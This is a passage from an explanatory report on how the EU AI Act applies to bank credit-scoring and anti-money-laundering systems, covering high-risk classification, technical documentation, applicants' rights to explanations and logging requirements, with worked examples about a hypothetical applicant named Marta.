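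Even a police tool that looks for suspicious patterns in transactions is normally outside point 6, according to the draft, although the patterns can lead to individuals. It becomes high-risk if it combines the transactions with personal data to build individual profiles and assesses personal characteristics. The Commission gives names and account numbers as examples of such data. Every bank's monitoring system contains both, so a compliance officer who read that passage alone could easily think it applied to banks.

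### Where the compliance guides go wrong

RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's guide to the Act for financial firms, wrongly states that AML and fraud detection systems are generally high-risk under Annex III. The guide appeared six days before the Commission's draft, but the mistake is clear from the Act itself. Point 5(b) has expressly excepted fraud detection since 2024, and no entry in the annex mentions a bank's own AML monitoring.

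The rule on profiling may be part of the explanation. Article 6(3) states that a system which profiles people is always high-risk, and AML systems often profile customers. However, the rule applies only to systems already listed in Annex III. It prevents those systems from being exempted from high-risk status, but doesn't add any systems to the list.

Ordinary transaction monitoring is not high-risk, but the reason is not that AML is a kind of fraud detection. An AML tool that also helps to decide who gets credit is high-risk, so exempting all AML tools as fraud detection would misclassify it.

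A bank that makes the first mistake will write technical documentation and prepare a conformity assessment that nobody requires, and may neglect the [separate rules on AML tools that do apply to it]. A bank that makes the second may leave a high-risk system out of its preparations for December 2027.

### The case for listing them anyway

The Commission's draft provides a good argument against the present list in Annex III. It puts a bank account first among the essential financial services, but concedes in a footnote that banks do not necessarily assess creditworthiness before opening one, and that the entry matters only where an AI system is intended for such an assessment. AML checks are a routine part of opening and keeping an account, so an AML score is more likely than a credit score to deprive someone of an account, yet Annex III leaves out AML scores.

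Without the account, the café owner would have no ordinary way to take card payments or pay rent and staff, which may well be worse than being refused a loan. The concern about discrimination in Recital 58 also applies here, because a system that treats regular transfers to certain countries as suspicious will flag many migrants who are supporting their families.

A hypothetical example shows why accuracy would matter. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million customers launder money, and its system flags 80% of them and 1% of everyone else. The system would flag 800 launderers and 9,990 innocent customers, so about 93% of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. An analyst who investigates each case properly can clear most of them. But a bank might decide that a customer who brings in €50 a year is not worth an hour of an analyst's time, and close the account instead.

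There are also serious arguments against classifying transaction monitoring as high-risk. Annex III classifies systems by their purpose, and transaction monitoring is meant to detect crime, whatever a bank later does with an account. Legislators evidently had AML work in mind, because Recital 59 covers financial intelligence units. AML law also imposes its own safeguards. A right to have the system's role explained would be hard to reconcile with the ban on telling customers about a suspicious-activity report.

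These objections are convincing for a tool that only queues cases for analysts. They are much less convincing for a score that a bank uses to refuse or close accounts, because that score, like a credit score, determines access to an essential service. The list is exhaustive, so nobody can close this gap by interpretation. But the European Commission must review the list every year and can add uses to it under certain conditions. A narrow entry for systems that decide on access to a bank account would answer the objection about purpose without making ordinary monitoring high-risk.

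### Six systems sorted

The table applies the four questions to six invented systems at Marta's bank.

| System | What settles the matter | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted model that scores applicants for car loans | It assesses individuals' creditworthiness, and profiling rules out the filter | High-risk |
| Logistic regression that scores the same applicants | Whether it is an AI system | Disputed; high-risk if it is one |
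| Software that sorts scanned loan documents into fixed folders | It performs a narrow procedural task and profiles nobody | Exempt under Article 6(3) |
| Detector of forged payslips | The fraud exception, even if a warning leads to a refusal | Not high-risk |
| Transaction monitoring that flags the café owner's deposits | Annex III does not list its purpose | Not high-risk |
| One customer score for fraud, AML and credit | Credit is one of its intended purposes | High-risk |

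The shared score is the case a bank is most likely to get wrong. Suppose a vendor sells a single "customer risk score" from 0 to 100. The bank blocks card payments above 80, opens an AML alert above 70 and refuses overdrafts above 60. The score also represents the customer's creditworthiness, even though the vendor might argue that its main purpose is fraud detection, and the fraud exception does not cover the AML function at all. However, the European Commission says that where a credit score has other purposes too, the conformity assessment need cover only the high-risk one. The vendor would therefore have to prove that the score meets the requirements when the bank uses it for overdrafts, but not that it is good at catching launderers.

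If the vendor instead built three separate models, each with its own output, only the credit model would be high-risk, provided the others did not feed into it. Forbidding credit use in the terms of service would not be enough to avoid high-risk classification if the vendor promoted the score in its sales brochure as a way to choose borrowers. The Commission expects any limit on use to be clear and consistent across all the provider's material.

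If the brochure and instructions confine the product to AML work, a bank that starts using its score to refuse overdrafts becomes the provider. The bank is then responsible for the technical documentation of a model that it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

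## Technical documentation and the information owed to users and applicants

A provider writes the technical documentation for the authorities and the instructions for use for the deployer. A deployer owes applicants a notice and, if they ask, an explanation. Authorities see the most detail, deployers see less, and applicants see the least. For example, a supervisor can read how the provider chose its training data, while a bank that buys the model may see only a few accuracy figures, and an applicant may get two sentences about their overdraft.

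Banks object most to the technical documentation requirement because they already document their models for bank supervisors. According to Linklaters, banks are preparing for the Act with system inventories and self-assessments, which should show how much of their existing documentation they can reuse.

### What banking law already makes lenders write down

Articles 174 and 175 of the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) apply to banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own risk models. Under Article 174, such a model must predict well, use representative data and have no material biases. The bank must validate it regularly, and people must review its results. Article 175 requires the bank to document the design of its rating system, the reasons for its criteria and every major change. For a statistical model, the bank must also set out the theory, assumptions, mathematical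 basis and data sources, test the model on loans from outside the period and sample used to build it, and note any circumstances in which it works badly.

The EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination and monitoring also cover banks that use the standard capital formulas. Under paragraph 53, a bank that uses new technology for lending should understand its models' assumptions and limits and monitor the models' performance. Under paragraph 54, it should also have procedures against bias, regularly check predictions against outcomes, and give staff a way to override the model. Under paragraph 55, it should document the method, the assumptions, the input data, the approach to preventing bias and the role of the outputs in decisions. Banks must make every effort to follow the guidelines, but the guidelines are less directly binding than the CRR.

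### Annex IV for one loan model

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine points that the documentation must cover. The table applies them to the logistic regression that scores Marta, assuming it counts as an AI system. "EBA" refers to the loan origination guidelines.

| Annex IV | What the bank would write | Banking counterpart | What the Act adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, link to the credit bureau's data, the loan officer's screen | Design and operation of the rating system (CRR 175) | Hardware, user interface, instructions for use |
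| 2(a)–(c). Design | Why it chose logistic regression, what each weight does | Theory, assumptions and mathematics (CRR 175, EBA 55) | Assumptions about groups of applicants; trade-offs made to meet the Act |
| 2(d). Data | Which past loans it used, how it cleaned them and labelled defaults | Sources, quality and representativeness (CRR 174–175, EBA 55) | More detail |
| 2(e). Human oversight | What loan officers need in order to judge a score | How human judgement and model combine (CRR 174) | An assessment of tools for interpreting the output |
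| 2(f). Planned changes | A yearly retraining and the tests it must pass | Major changes, once made (CRR 175) | A description in advance |
| 2(g). Testing | Results on later loans and on loans kept out of training | The same tests (CRR 175) | Potentially discriminatory impacts; signed and dated reports |
| 2(h). Cybersecurity | Protection against tampering | Digital Operational Resilience Act | Attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data |
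| 3. Capabilities and limits | Accuracy overall and by group, possible harm to applicants | Where the model works badly (CRR 175) | Accuracy by group; risks to fundamental rights |
| 4. Metrics | Why its measures of accuracy suit car loans | Part of validation | A written justification |
| 5. Risk management | How it finds and reduces risks | Mostly risks to the bank | Risks to applicants |
| 6. Changes made | A history of versions | Major changes (CRR 175) | All relevant changes |
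| 7–8. Standards and declaration | Standards applied, signed declaration of conformity | None | Both items |
| 9. Monitoring after release | How it will track performance | Regular validation (CRR 174, EBA 53) | A plan that covers compliance with the Act |

Much of this could come directly from the bank's existing model file. Documentation that satisfies Article 175 would include the weights in Marta's score, the reason for counting missed payments, the loans used to set the weights, and the test results.

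The overlap is smaller for bias, because the CRR and the Act use the word for different faults. In capital rules, a model is biased if its risk estimates are systematically too high or too low. Article 10 of the Act also covers biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The model that predicted a 6% default rate for newcomers whose true rate was 4.2% has both faults, and a validator who checks only the total would miss them. Annex IV requires the accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons", so the bank would have to check newcomers separately.

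The Act does not list the groups for which a provider must document a system's accuracy. To identify them, Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, looks to EU non-discrimination law. This law prohibits direct discrimination, where someone is worse off because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin, and indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral factor has that effect. A lender can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate means. Some errors affect only people with a combination of characteristics, as when a model is accurate for women and for older people but not for older women. Meding says it is an open question whether the Court of Justice recognises such cases as a separate form of discrimination, so a provider cannot tell how finely it must divide its applicants.

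The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of groups. Suppose a model sorts people into a low-risk class, where 2% default, and a high-risk class, where 12% do, and these rates are correct for two groups of 1,000 applicants each. The bank refuses everyone in the high-risk class, which includes 200 people from group A and 600 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, if all got loans | 40 | 80 |
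| Would repay | 960 | 920 |
| Would repay, but refused | 176 | 528 |
| Share of good payers refused | 18% | 57% |

The model is fair by one common measure, since a given risk class means the same for everyone, but very unfair by another, since a reliable borrower in group B is three times as likely to be refused. No realistic model can satisfy both measures when default rates differ between groups. Meding warns that a developer can pick whichever metric makes a model look fair. Annex IV does not prevent this, but it requires the provider to name its metrics, defend them and record the trade-offs.

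Under Article 77, in the version marked up by Osborne Clarke, a national equality body can also obtain this documentation through the market surveillance authority if its work requires it. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether a lender has broken fundamental rights law, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. The CRR gives equality bodies no comparable access to a bank's model file.

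Smaller lenders will have less technical documentation to write. The European Commission's *Article 11* includes the July 2026 amendment that lets small mid-caps, as well as small and medium-sized firms, provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form that the Commission must design. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, matches the Act's articles to practical steps for providers.

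### Keeping the file and signing it off

The provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality-management records and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system's release. If Marta's bank puts its model into service in January 2028, it must keep these records until January 2038, even if it replaces the model in 2030. Banks keep the technical documentation as part of their records under financial law. That rule determines where the documentation is filed but includes no shorter period, so a bank would be unwise to apply one from its own archive policy.

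Article 17 lists thirteen elements of a quality management system, from test procedures to the responsibilities of managers, and the relief for banks covers ten of them. A bank that uses the relief has to take harmonised standards into account, which would include EN 18286 on quality management once the Commission cites it. A software company that sells scores to banks does not qualify for the relief, because it is not a financial institution. The relief does not change what the technical documentation must contain.

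The provider's self-assessment then follows three steps set out in Annex VI:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the model meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.
3. It verifies that the way it developed the model, and the way it will monitor it, match the documentation.

The declaration of conformity must also state that the system complies with data protection law if it processes personal data. The provider then adds a CE marking, the label that indicates conformity with EU product rules. Any later substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

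Banking law is stricter than the AI Act on this point. A bank may not use its own model to calculate capital requirements without its supervisor's permission, whereas under the AI Act the organisation that writes the technical documentation also decides whether it is good enough. An authority might never read the documentation unless a complaint or an inspection prompts it to.

The provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database before release. The entry includes the system's intended purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, the declaration of conformity and the electronic instructions for use. Entries for credit systems are public, so Marta, or a consumer group acting for people like her, could read the instructions for the model that scored her, even if the bank built it for its own use. She could learn more from the database than from the bank's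 notice, but publication also gives providers a reason to keep their instructions vague.

### The lender's assessment of fundamental rights

The technical documentation describes a model that several lenders may use in different ways. Article 27 therefore requires each deployer of a credit-scoring system to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The same duty applies to systems for life and health insurance, but most private companies do not have it for other high-risk systems.

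In its assessment, Marta's bank might write that it will score every car-loan application, about 3,000 a month, until it rebuilds the model in two years. It would name the people most likely to be affected, such as newcomers with short credit histories and self-employed people with irregular incomes, and describe how the model could harm them. It would also explain who oversees the model, what the bank will do if the harm occurs, and how applicants can complain. In similar cases, the bank may reuse an earlier assessment or the provider's, but it must update any outdated part.

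Most of these lenders already carry out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires when systematic, automated evaluation of people has serious consequences for them. It overlaps with the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, since both describe the processing and the risks to individuals. Since the July 2026 amendments, a deployer can refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them into the fundamental rights assessment, and the AI Office must provide a template that allows this.

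Companies normally keep a data protection assessment to themselves and consult the data protection authority only if they cannot reduce a high risk, but Article 27 requires the bank to send the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority in every case. The public will not see these results, because only public bodies have to register their use of a system and publish a summary of the assessment.

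### What a vendor must tell a lender

If a bank buys its scoring model, the vendor writes the technical documentation. The Act does not entitle the bank to read it, but the bank does receive instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must be clear enough for the bank to interpret the score and use it properly. They cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce it, risks to fundamental rights, oversight measures, planned changes and maintenance.

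Article 15 requires the vendor to declare the level of accuracy and the metric used, but it leaves the choice of metric open. The most familiar metric, the share of correct predictions, is almost useless for loans. If 4.2% of applicants default, a model that predicts that everyone will repay is right 95.8% of the time.

Lenders more often use the area under the curve, or AUC. An AUC of 0.78 means that, for a randomly chosen pair of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model has a 78% chance of giving the defaulter the higher risk. AUC measures how well the model ranks people, but not whether its probabilities are correct. If a fault doubled every estimate, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but Marta's estimated risk would rise from 4.7% to 9.4%, and a bank with a 5% cut-off would refuse her. A lender with a fixed cut-off therefore also needs to know how accurate the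 probabilities are, which instructions that declare only an AUC would leave out.

The declared figure also comes from the vendor's test loans. Suppose a vendor tests its model on borrowers with long credit histories in Germany and France, and a bank in Portugal uses it for first-time borrowers. The vendor must disclose foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy, such as a short credit history, but may have no figures for them. It must give the bank figures for particular groups only "when appropriate", whereas Annex IV requires the same information in the technical documentation without that condition. A vendor might therefore record poor accuracy for first-time borrowers in its technical documentation and argue that the bank did not need the figure. That argument would be hard to defend if the bank is meant to score these borrowers, since Article 27 requires it to assess the risks to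 them.

### When the vendor withholds the model

Under Article 175 of the CRR, a bank whose vendor refuses or limits access to proprietary information must still satisfy its supervisor that it meets the documentation requirements. A bank that is only a deployer has less to document under the AI Act, but it still needs enough information to oversee the model and explain its decisions.

The bank can get some of that information without the vendor's help. It can run the model on its own past loans and compare predictions with outcomes, in total and by group. If it supplies the inputs itself, it can also change one fact about an applicant at a time and see how the score changes. Neither method works well for a credit bureau's score when the bank sends only a name and address and receives a number. The bank then depends on the bureau for the reasons behind the score, and should insist on them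 in the contract.

When a bank builds its own high-risk system around a vendor's component, Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply with the Act. This requirement does not apply to free and open-source components, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

A bank that uses an anti-money-laundering score to refuse overdrafts becomes the score's provider and has to rely on Article 25(2), which obliges the original vendor to cooperate. The July 2026 amendments specify that the vendor has to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. But the vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. It is uncertain whether instructions that merely describe the product as an anti-money-laundering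 tool are clear enough. Vendors can remove the doubt with one sentence in the contract, and most will have good reason to. The bank would then have to write the technical documentation without the vendor's help or stop using the score for overdrafts.

### What Marta can find out

Article 26(11) requires the bank to tell Marta that it is using a high-risk system to make or support a decision about her. A line in the application form might be enough, since the article does not require the bank to describe the model. To learn why the bank refused her, she has to use one of three rights to an explanation.

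| Law | When it applies | What she can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision is fully automated and affects her significantly | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Her creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic, the risks and the effect on the decision |
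| AI Act, Article 86 | The decision uses a high-risk system's output and affects her significantly, and no other EU law gives her the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

**Data protection law.** The Court of Justice explained the GDPR right to information about automated decisions on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her ability to pay as too low. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and it refused to explain fully, partly to protect trade secrets.

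The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) emphasises that this right exists so that the person can understand the decision well enough to contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would achieve that. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

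For example, suppose Marta had missed two payments, so the model estimated her probability of default at 8.3% and the bank refused her. To explain the refusal, the bank could tell her that with one missed payment the figure would have been 4.7%, below its 5% cut-off. It could add that if she had not been using her overdraft, the figure would have been just under 5% even with two missed payments. She could then pay off the overdraft and apply again, or object if the bank had counted a payment she made on time as missed.

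The bank can also produce such comparisons for gradient-boosted trees by rerunning the model with changed data. They are less reliable there, because a change that helps Marta may not help someone with a slightly different history, so the explanation should come from her own data rather than a general list of what the model considers.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret. A vendor can therefore still protect its model's exact weights in some cases, but it cannot decide alone how much an applicant learns. The conflict may not arise for many credit refusals, because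 telling an applicant that her overdraft counted against her reveals very little about the model.

The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions. Under the Court's SCHUFA judgment, a credit bureau's score counts as one if the lender draws strongly on it, but a decision may still fall outside the right if a loan officer actually weighs the case. Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive avoids this question because it applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. It also lets the consumer ask for human intervention, and a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant if it used automated processing.

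Member states had to pass national laws by 20 November 2025 and must apply them from 20 November 2026, so this right should be available more than a year before the AI Act's credit duties. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including Marta's. But a directive binds private lenders only through national law. If her country is late, she cannot rely directly on Article 18 against her bank, although its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

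### What is left for Article 86

The third paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 86* limits the AI Act's right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide one. Marta can ask for an explanation under consumer credit law, so she may not need Article 86. AlgoSoc expects the article to have limited practical effect for a similar reason, because the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation.

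Someone who runs a café in their own name and wants to borrow €30,000 for a new kitchen could need the right to an explanation under Article 86. The Consumer Credit Directive does not apply because the loan is for a business, and the GDPR right probably does not apply either if a loan officer properly considers the score before deciding. But if the scoring model uses the owner's private finances, it is presumably high-risk, and Article 86 would give the owner an explanation that no other EU law guarantees. The same may be true of a tenant whose landlord takes a score into account but makes the decision personally.

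BEUC argues that an explanation should also help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data, poor validation or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to the market surveillance authority. It wants guidelines that encourage lenders to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse. The Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium) says in its manual for businesses, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

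The purpose is sound, but Article 86's wording supports only part of BEUC's reading. The article requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not mention training data or validation. BEUC also accepts that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does, so many fully automated refusals would lack the broader explanation BEUC wants unless courts interpret data protection law to require it.

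Individual explanations also have a practical limit. A newcomer could receive a perfect account of their own score and still not discover that the model overestimates the risk of newcomers as a group, because that error appears only when someone compares predictions with outcomes for many borrowers. The technical documentation and an equality body's access to it are better suited to finding this error than individual explanations.

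### How far the duties duplicate existing law

The claim of duplication is strongest for large banks that calculate capital requirements with their own models. If such a bank also uses its capital model to score applicants, it already has most of the technical content that Annex IV requires. Banks on the standard capital formulas are subject to the EBA's guidelines but not to the detailed duties in Articles 174 and 175. A consumer lender that is not a bank may be subject to neither, although consumer credit law requires it to document how it assesses creditworthiness. A software vendor has only the documentation its customers demand. Such lenders and vendors could have to produce most of the file from scratch.

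| Duty | How much existing law already requires |
|---|---|
| Method, data and general testing | Most of it, for banks with their own capital models |
| Accuracy by group and risks to applicants' rights | A documented approach to bias, but not these results |
| Declaration of conformity and registration | Nothing equivalent |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Much of the analysis, but not the routine report to an authority |
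| Instructions for deployers | Some of it, through the bank's duty to understand bought-in models |
| Explanation to a consumer | Nearly all of it |

The EBA found no immediate need to issue new guidelines or revise its existing ones, and plans instead to promote a common approach among supervisors, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. Banks can reduce repetition by keeping one set of test results and an index showing which results apply to which law. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) proposes a single evidence base of this kind for the AI Act and two voluntary frameworks, with credit scoring as one of the worked examples. Dhiman cautions that a voluntary certificate cannot replace legal conformity.

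The extra work will also depend on which group a bank examines. Every lender knows its borrowers' ages and can repeat an existing accuracy test for people under 30. Few record ethnic origin, and the Consumer Credit Directive prohibits them from using such sensitive data to assess creditworthiness. The AI Act allows providers, under strict conditions, to process this data to detect bias, but a bank that has never collected it has no test results to reuse.

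## Logging and record-keeping

Technical documentation describes how a model is meant to work, while a log records what it did in a particular case, such as which data it received about an applicant and what score it produced. Without a log, a bank might be able to explain its scoring model in general but not establish why it refused one applicant two years ago.

### What Article 12 requires

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. A loan officer who types up a note after each refusal does not satisfy this, however careful the note. The logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose, and the Act gives them three uses:

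- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which a substantial modification may have occurred
- helping the provider to monitor the system after release
- helping the deployer to monitor it in use.

For a credit model, a risk might come from a faulty data feed that adds a missed payment to thousands of applicants' records. If the log includes inputs, an analyst can see that the share of applicants with two or more missed payments jumped from 6% to 15% overnight. A log of only decisions would show more refusals but not the cause. A substantial modification might appear in the log as a model version that nobody had planned or assessed.

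The Act does not list the events a lender must record. Its only list of minimum log contents, in Article 12(3), applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as software that searches camera footage for known faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change Article 12.

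The Commission has not yet issued guidance to fill the gap. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's May draft covers only classification and that guidance on the duties themselves is to follow.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

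A bank that builds and runs its own model controls all the logs. If it uses a score that a vendor calculates on its own servers, the vendor may hold the inputs and the model version while the bank holds the decision and the loan officer's name. Both could keep their logs as required and still be unable to reconstruct a refusal unless their records share an application number. The vendor's instructions must describe, where relevant, how the bank can collect, store and interpret the logs. The bank should settle the rest in the contract, including how quickly the vendor must hand over a log entry when an applicant complains. A competent authority that gives reasons can demand access to any logs the provider controls.

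The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short to check a credit model, because banks usually compare its predictions with defaults over twelve months. For loans the bank grants, an "appropriate" period should therefore be well over a year. The bank may also need the logs of refused applications to answer complaints, defend itself in court or check for bias. If it deleted them after six months, it would still have the model's technical documentation years after losing the record of how the model treated each applicant.

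Both articles require banks to keep the logs as part of the records they hold under financial law. The relief for monitoring goes further, because banks can fulfil that duty by following financial rules. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page has no equivalent provision for logs, so a bank that follows those rules must still keep them.

### The log entry for a refused loan

Suppose Marta applies for her car loan in March 2028, and the credit bureau reports two missed payments instead of one. The bank's log entry might look like this:

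| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Application | No. 48213 | Which other records belong to this case? |
| Time | 2028-03-14, 10:42:07, UTC+1 | Which data and rules applied at that moment? |
| Model version | Car-loan scorecard 2.3, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Was this the model the bank had assessed and released? |
| Input snapshot | Repayments 30% of income; 2 missed payments; overdraft half used; 4 years in job | Were the facts about her correct? |
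| Input source | Stored copy of bureau report 771904 | Where did a wrong fact come from? |
| Score | 8.3% probability of default; 583 points | Does a recalculation give the same result? |
| Cut-off | 5.0%, lending policy 11 | Did the bank apply its usual limit? |
| Reason codes | Missed payments; repayments relative to income | Does the explanation she received match the calculation? |
| Reviewer | Loan officer 4471, file open for 4 minutes | Did an authorised person look at the case? |
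| Override | None; refusal confirmed | Did the officer depart from the score, and why? |

Reason codes are short labels for the factors that did most to raise her estimated risk.

Marta objects that she missed only one payment. An investigator sees from the input snapshot that the model counted two. The stored bureau report lists the same late payment under both an old and a new account number. Scorecard 2.3 gives 4.7% with one missed payment, so the bank refused her the loan because of the error. The investigator can then search the log for other applicants whose payments the bank counted twice.

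This works because the bank kept a copy of the report. A link to Marta's current bureau record would take less space, but the bureau might have corrected the record by the time she complained. The investigator would then see one missed payment in the record and a score that did not match it.

The legal basis for the last two rows of the table is weaker than for the others. Biometric systems are the only ones for which the Act expressly requires logs to name the people who verify a result, so a lender can argue that legislators deliberately left reviewers out of other logs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues, however, that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough to comply where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that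 nobody exercised.

The paper identifies a real weakness in such logs, but Article 12 does not clearly support its legal conclusion. A bank still has good reason to record the reviewer's identity, because it must assign competent people to oversee the system. The privacy professionals' association IAPP warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, written before the postponement, that an organisational chart does not prove they did so. It suggests recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide and what should make them intervene.

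### Reproducing a decision years later

For a fixed scorecard, an investigator can recalculate Marta's result by hand: −4.5 + 0.75 + 1.20 + 0.55 − 0.40 = −2.4, which converts to 8.3%. The investigator needs her inputs, the model's starting value and its weights. The bank must also have kept the rules that turned raw data into inputs, such as how many days late a payment must be to count as missed, and what value the model uses if an applicant leaves a field blank. For gradient-boosted trees, the investigator needs the model file and the version of the software that ran it.

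Most of this changes only when the bank releases a new version, so the bank can store it once and refer to it in each log entry. If each entry takes up 2 kilobytes and the bank receives 3,000 applications a month, a year of entries takes up 72 megabytes. Bureau reports would add to this, but storage costs are not a serious objection to logging a scorecard.

An engineer needs more records to find out why version 2.3 has its weights. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide from aai-institute, recommends unique identifiers for data sets and for each training run, so that an engineer can trace a bad result back to the data behind it. The guide links these records to Article 12, although they also overlap with the technical documentation.

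A language model makes reconstruction harder because it generates text piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness. Suppose the bank uses one to read applicants' account statements and work out how much of their income goes on loan repayments, and the scorecard then uses that figure.

This time the bureau correctly reports one missed payment, but the language model misclassifies Marta's monthly transfer of €140 to her sister as a loan repayment. This raises her repayments from 30% to 35% of her €2,800 income. If each percentage point adds 0.025 to her total, her estimated risk rises from 4.7% to 5.3%, and the bank refuses her. An investigator who checks only the scorecard will get 5.3% every time and find nothing wrong.

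To investigate the earlier step, the bank would need:

- the statements exactly as the language model received them
- the complete instructions sent with them, and anything the model looked up
- the exact model version, since a vendor may update a product without changing its name
- the settings that control randomness
- the model's full answer, and the rule that extracted the 35% from it.

A bank has to log a language model's original answer, even if it also keeps everything needed to run the model again. A second run may produce a different answer, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model, so the bank may never recover an answer it loses. It can recalculate a lost scorecard result from the inputs.

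### What the draft standards specify

Two draft standards cover logging in more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logs, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international text supplies the technical specification and the European text connects it to the AI Act. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. As drafts, they give a bank no presumption of conformity.

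The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) draft *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. An authority or the provider must be able to use that reconstruction to verify that the system matched the released version and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition and still not help Marta, because the released version processed the duplicated payment within its intended purpose.

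Under the draft, the provider decides how much traceability its system needs, based partly on the harm the system could do. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute it. Harm includes economic interference with a person's fundamental rights, even if the person is unaware of it, so a discriminatory loan refusal would count.

Whether a refusal is irreversible is debatable. Marta may be able to borrow elsewhere next month, but a family refused a mortgage may permanently lose the house they wanted. The answer greatly affects how long logs should be kept, because a bank might take years to discover that its model overestimates the risk of newcomers.

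The draft defines events broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen, such as a nightly credit bureau update that never arrives. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from Germany's standards body, lists in its contents a summary table of events to log and separate clauses on possible substantial modifications and on monitoring by deployers. But the standard covers every sector, so a lender has to work out what these categories mean for missed payments and cut-offs.

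In CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025, a log entry can contain a timestamp, the component or person that created the entry, the type of event, the data and a severity level. The draft gives a user's decision to override the system as an example of an event type, which supports including the override in Marta's entry.

Three kinds of trigger can create an entry:

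| Trigger | Example for a credit model |
|---|---|
| Operation | An applicant's stated income is 100 times the usual figure |
| Automated monitoring | Scores drift downwards over several months |
| Human oversight | A loan officer overrides a refusal |

The provider chooses which events to log based on risk, so two lenders could both follow the draft and keep quite different logs. The provider must explain its choices in the technical documentation, including how precise the timestamps are, which limits it set for privacy and what happens if the log runs out of space. If a lender's system keeps scoring applicants after its log is full, nobody can later check those decisions.

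According to the draft's introduction, developers also cannot fully know what to log until a system is in use. This is hard to reconcile with a conformity assessment that the provider must complete before release. The European draft includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, but reassessment cannot recover details that nobody recorded in the first months.

The drafts do not give supervisors a common format either. An early proposal from the British standards body, BSI's *AI system logging*, envisaged machine-readable formats for logs. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the international draft imposes no fixed format and includes only a sample data structure. This lets banks keep their existing software, but a supervisor who wants to compare refusals at twenty banks may first have to convert each bank's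 logs.

The early proposal also treated the definition of a substantial modification as out of scope, and the later European draft largely repeats the Act's definition. The bank can see from a log that retraining moved Marta's total from −3.0 to −2.9, but it still has to decide whether the change affects the model's compliance.

### Full logs and data protection

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a bank may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and may keep them in identifiable form only for as long as it needs them. But an investigator wants as much data as possible, because nobody knows in advance which detail an applicant will dispute.

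Logs raise a serious privacy concern because account statements can reveal someone's illness, religion or trade union membership through payments to a clinic, church or union. A log that copies the statements stores this information a second time, where engineers, auditors and vendors may be able to read it. The information may be about a refused applicant who has no continuing relationship with the bank. The log also contains data on employees, and a manager could use the four minutes that officer 4471 spent on Marta's case to measure the officer's productivity.

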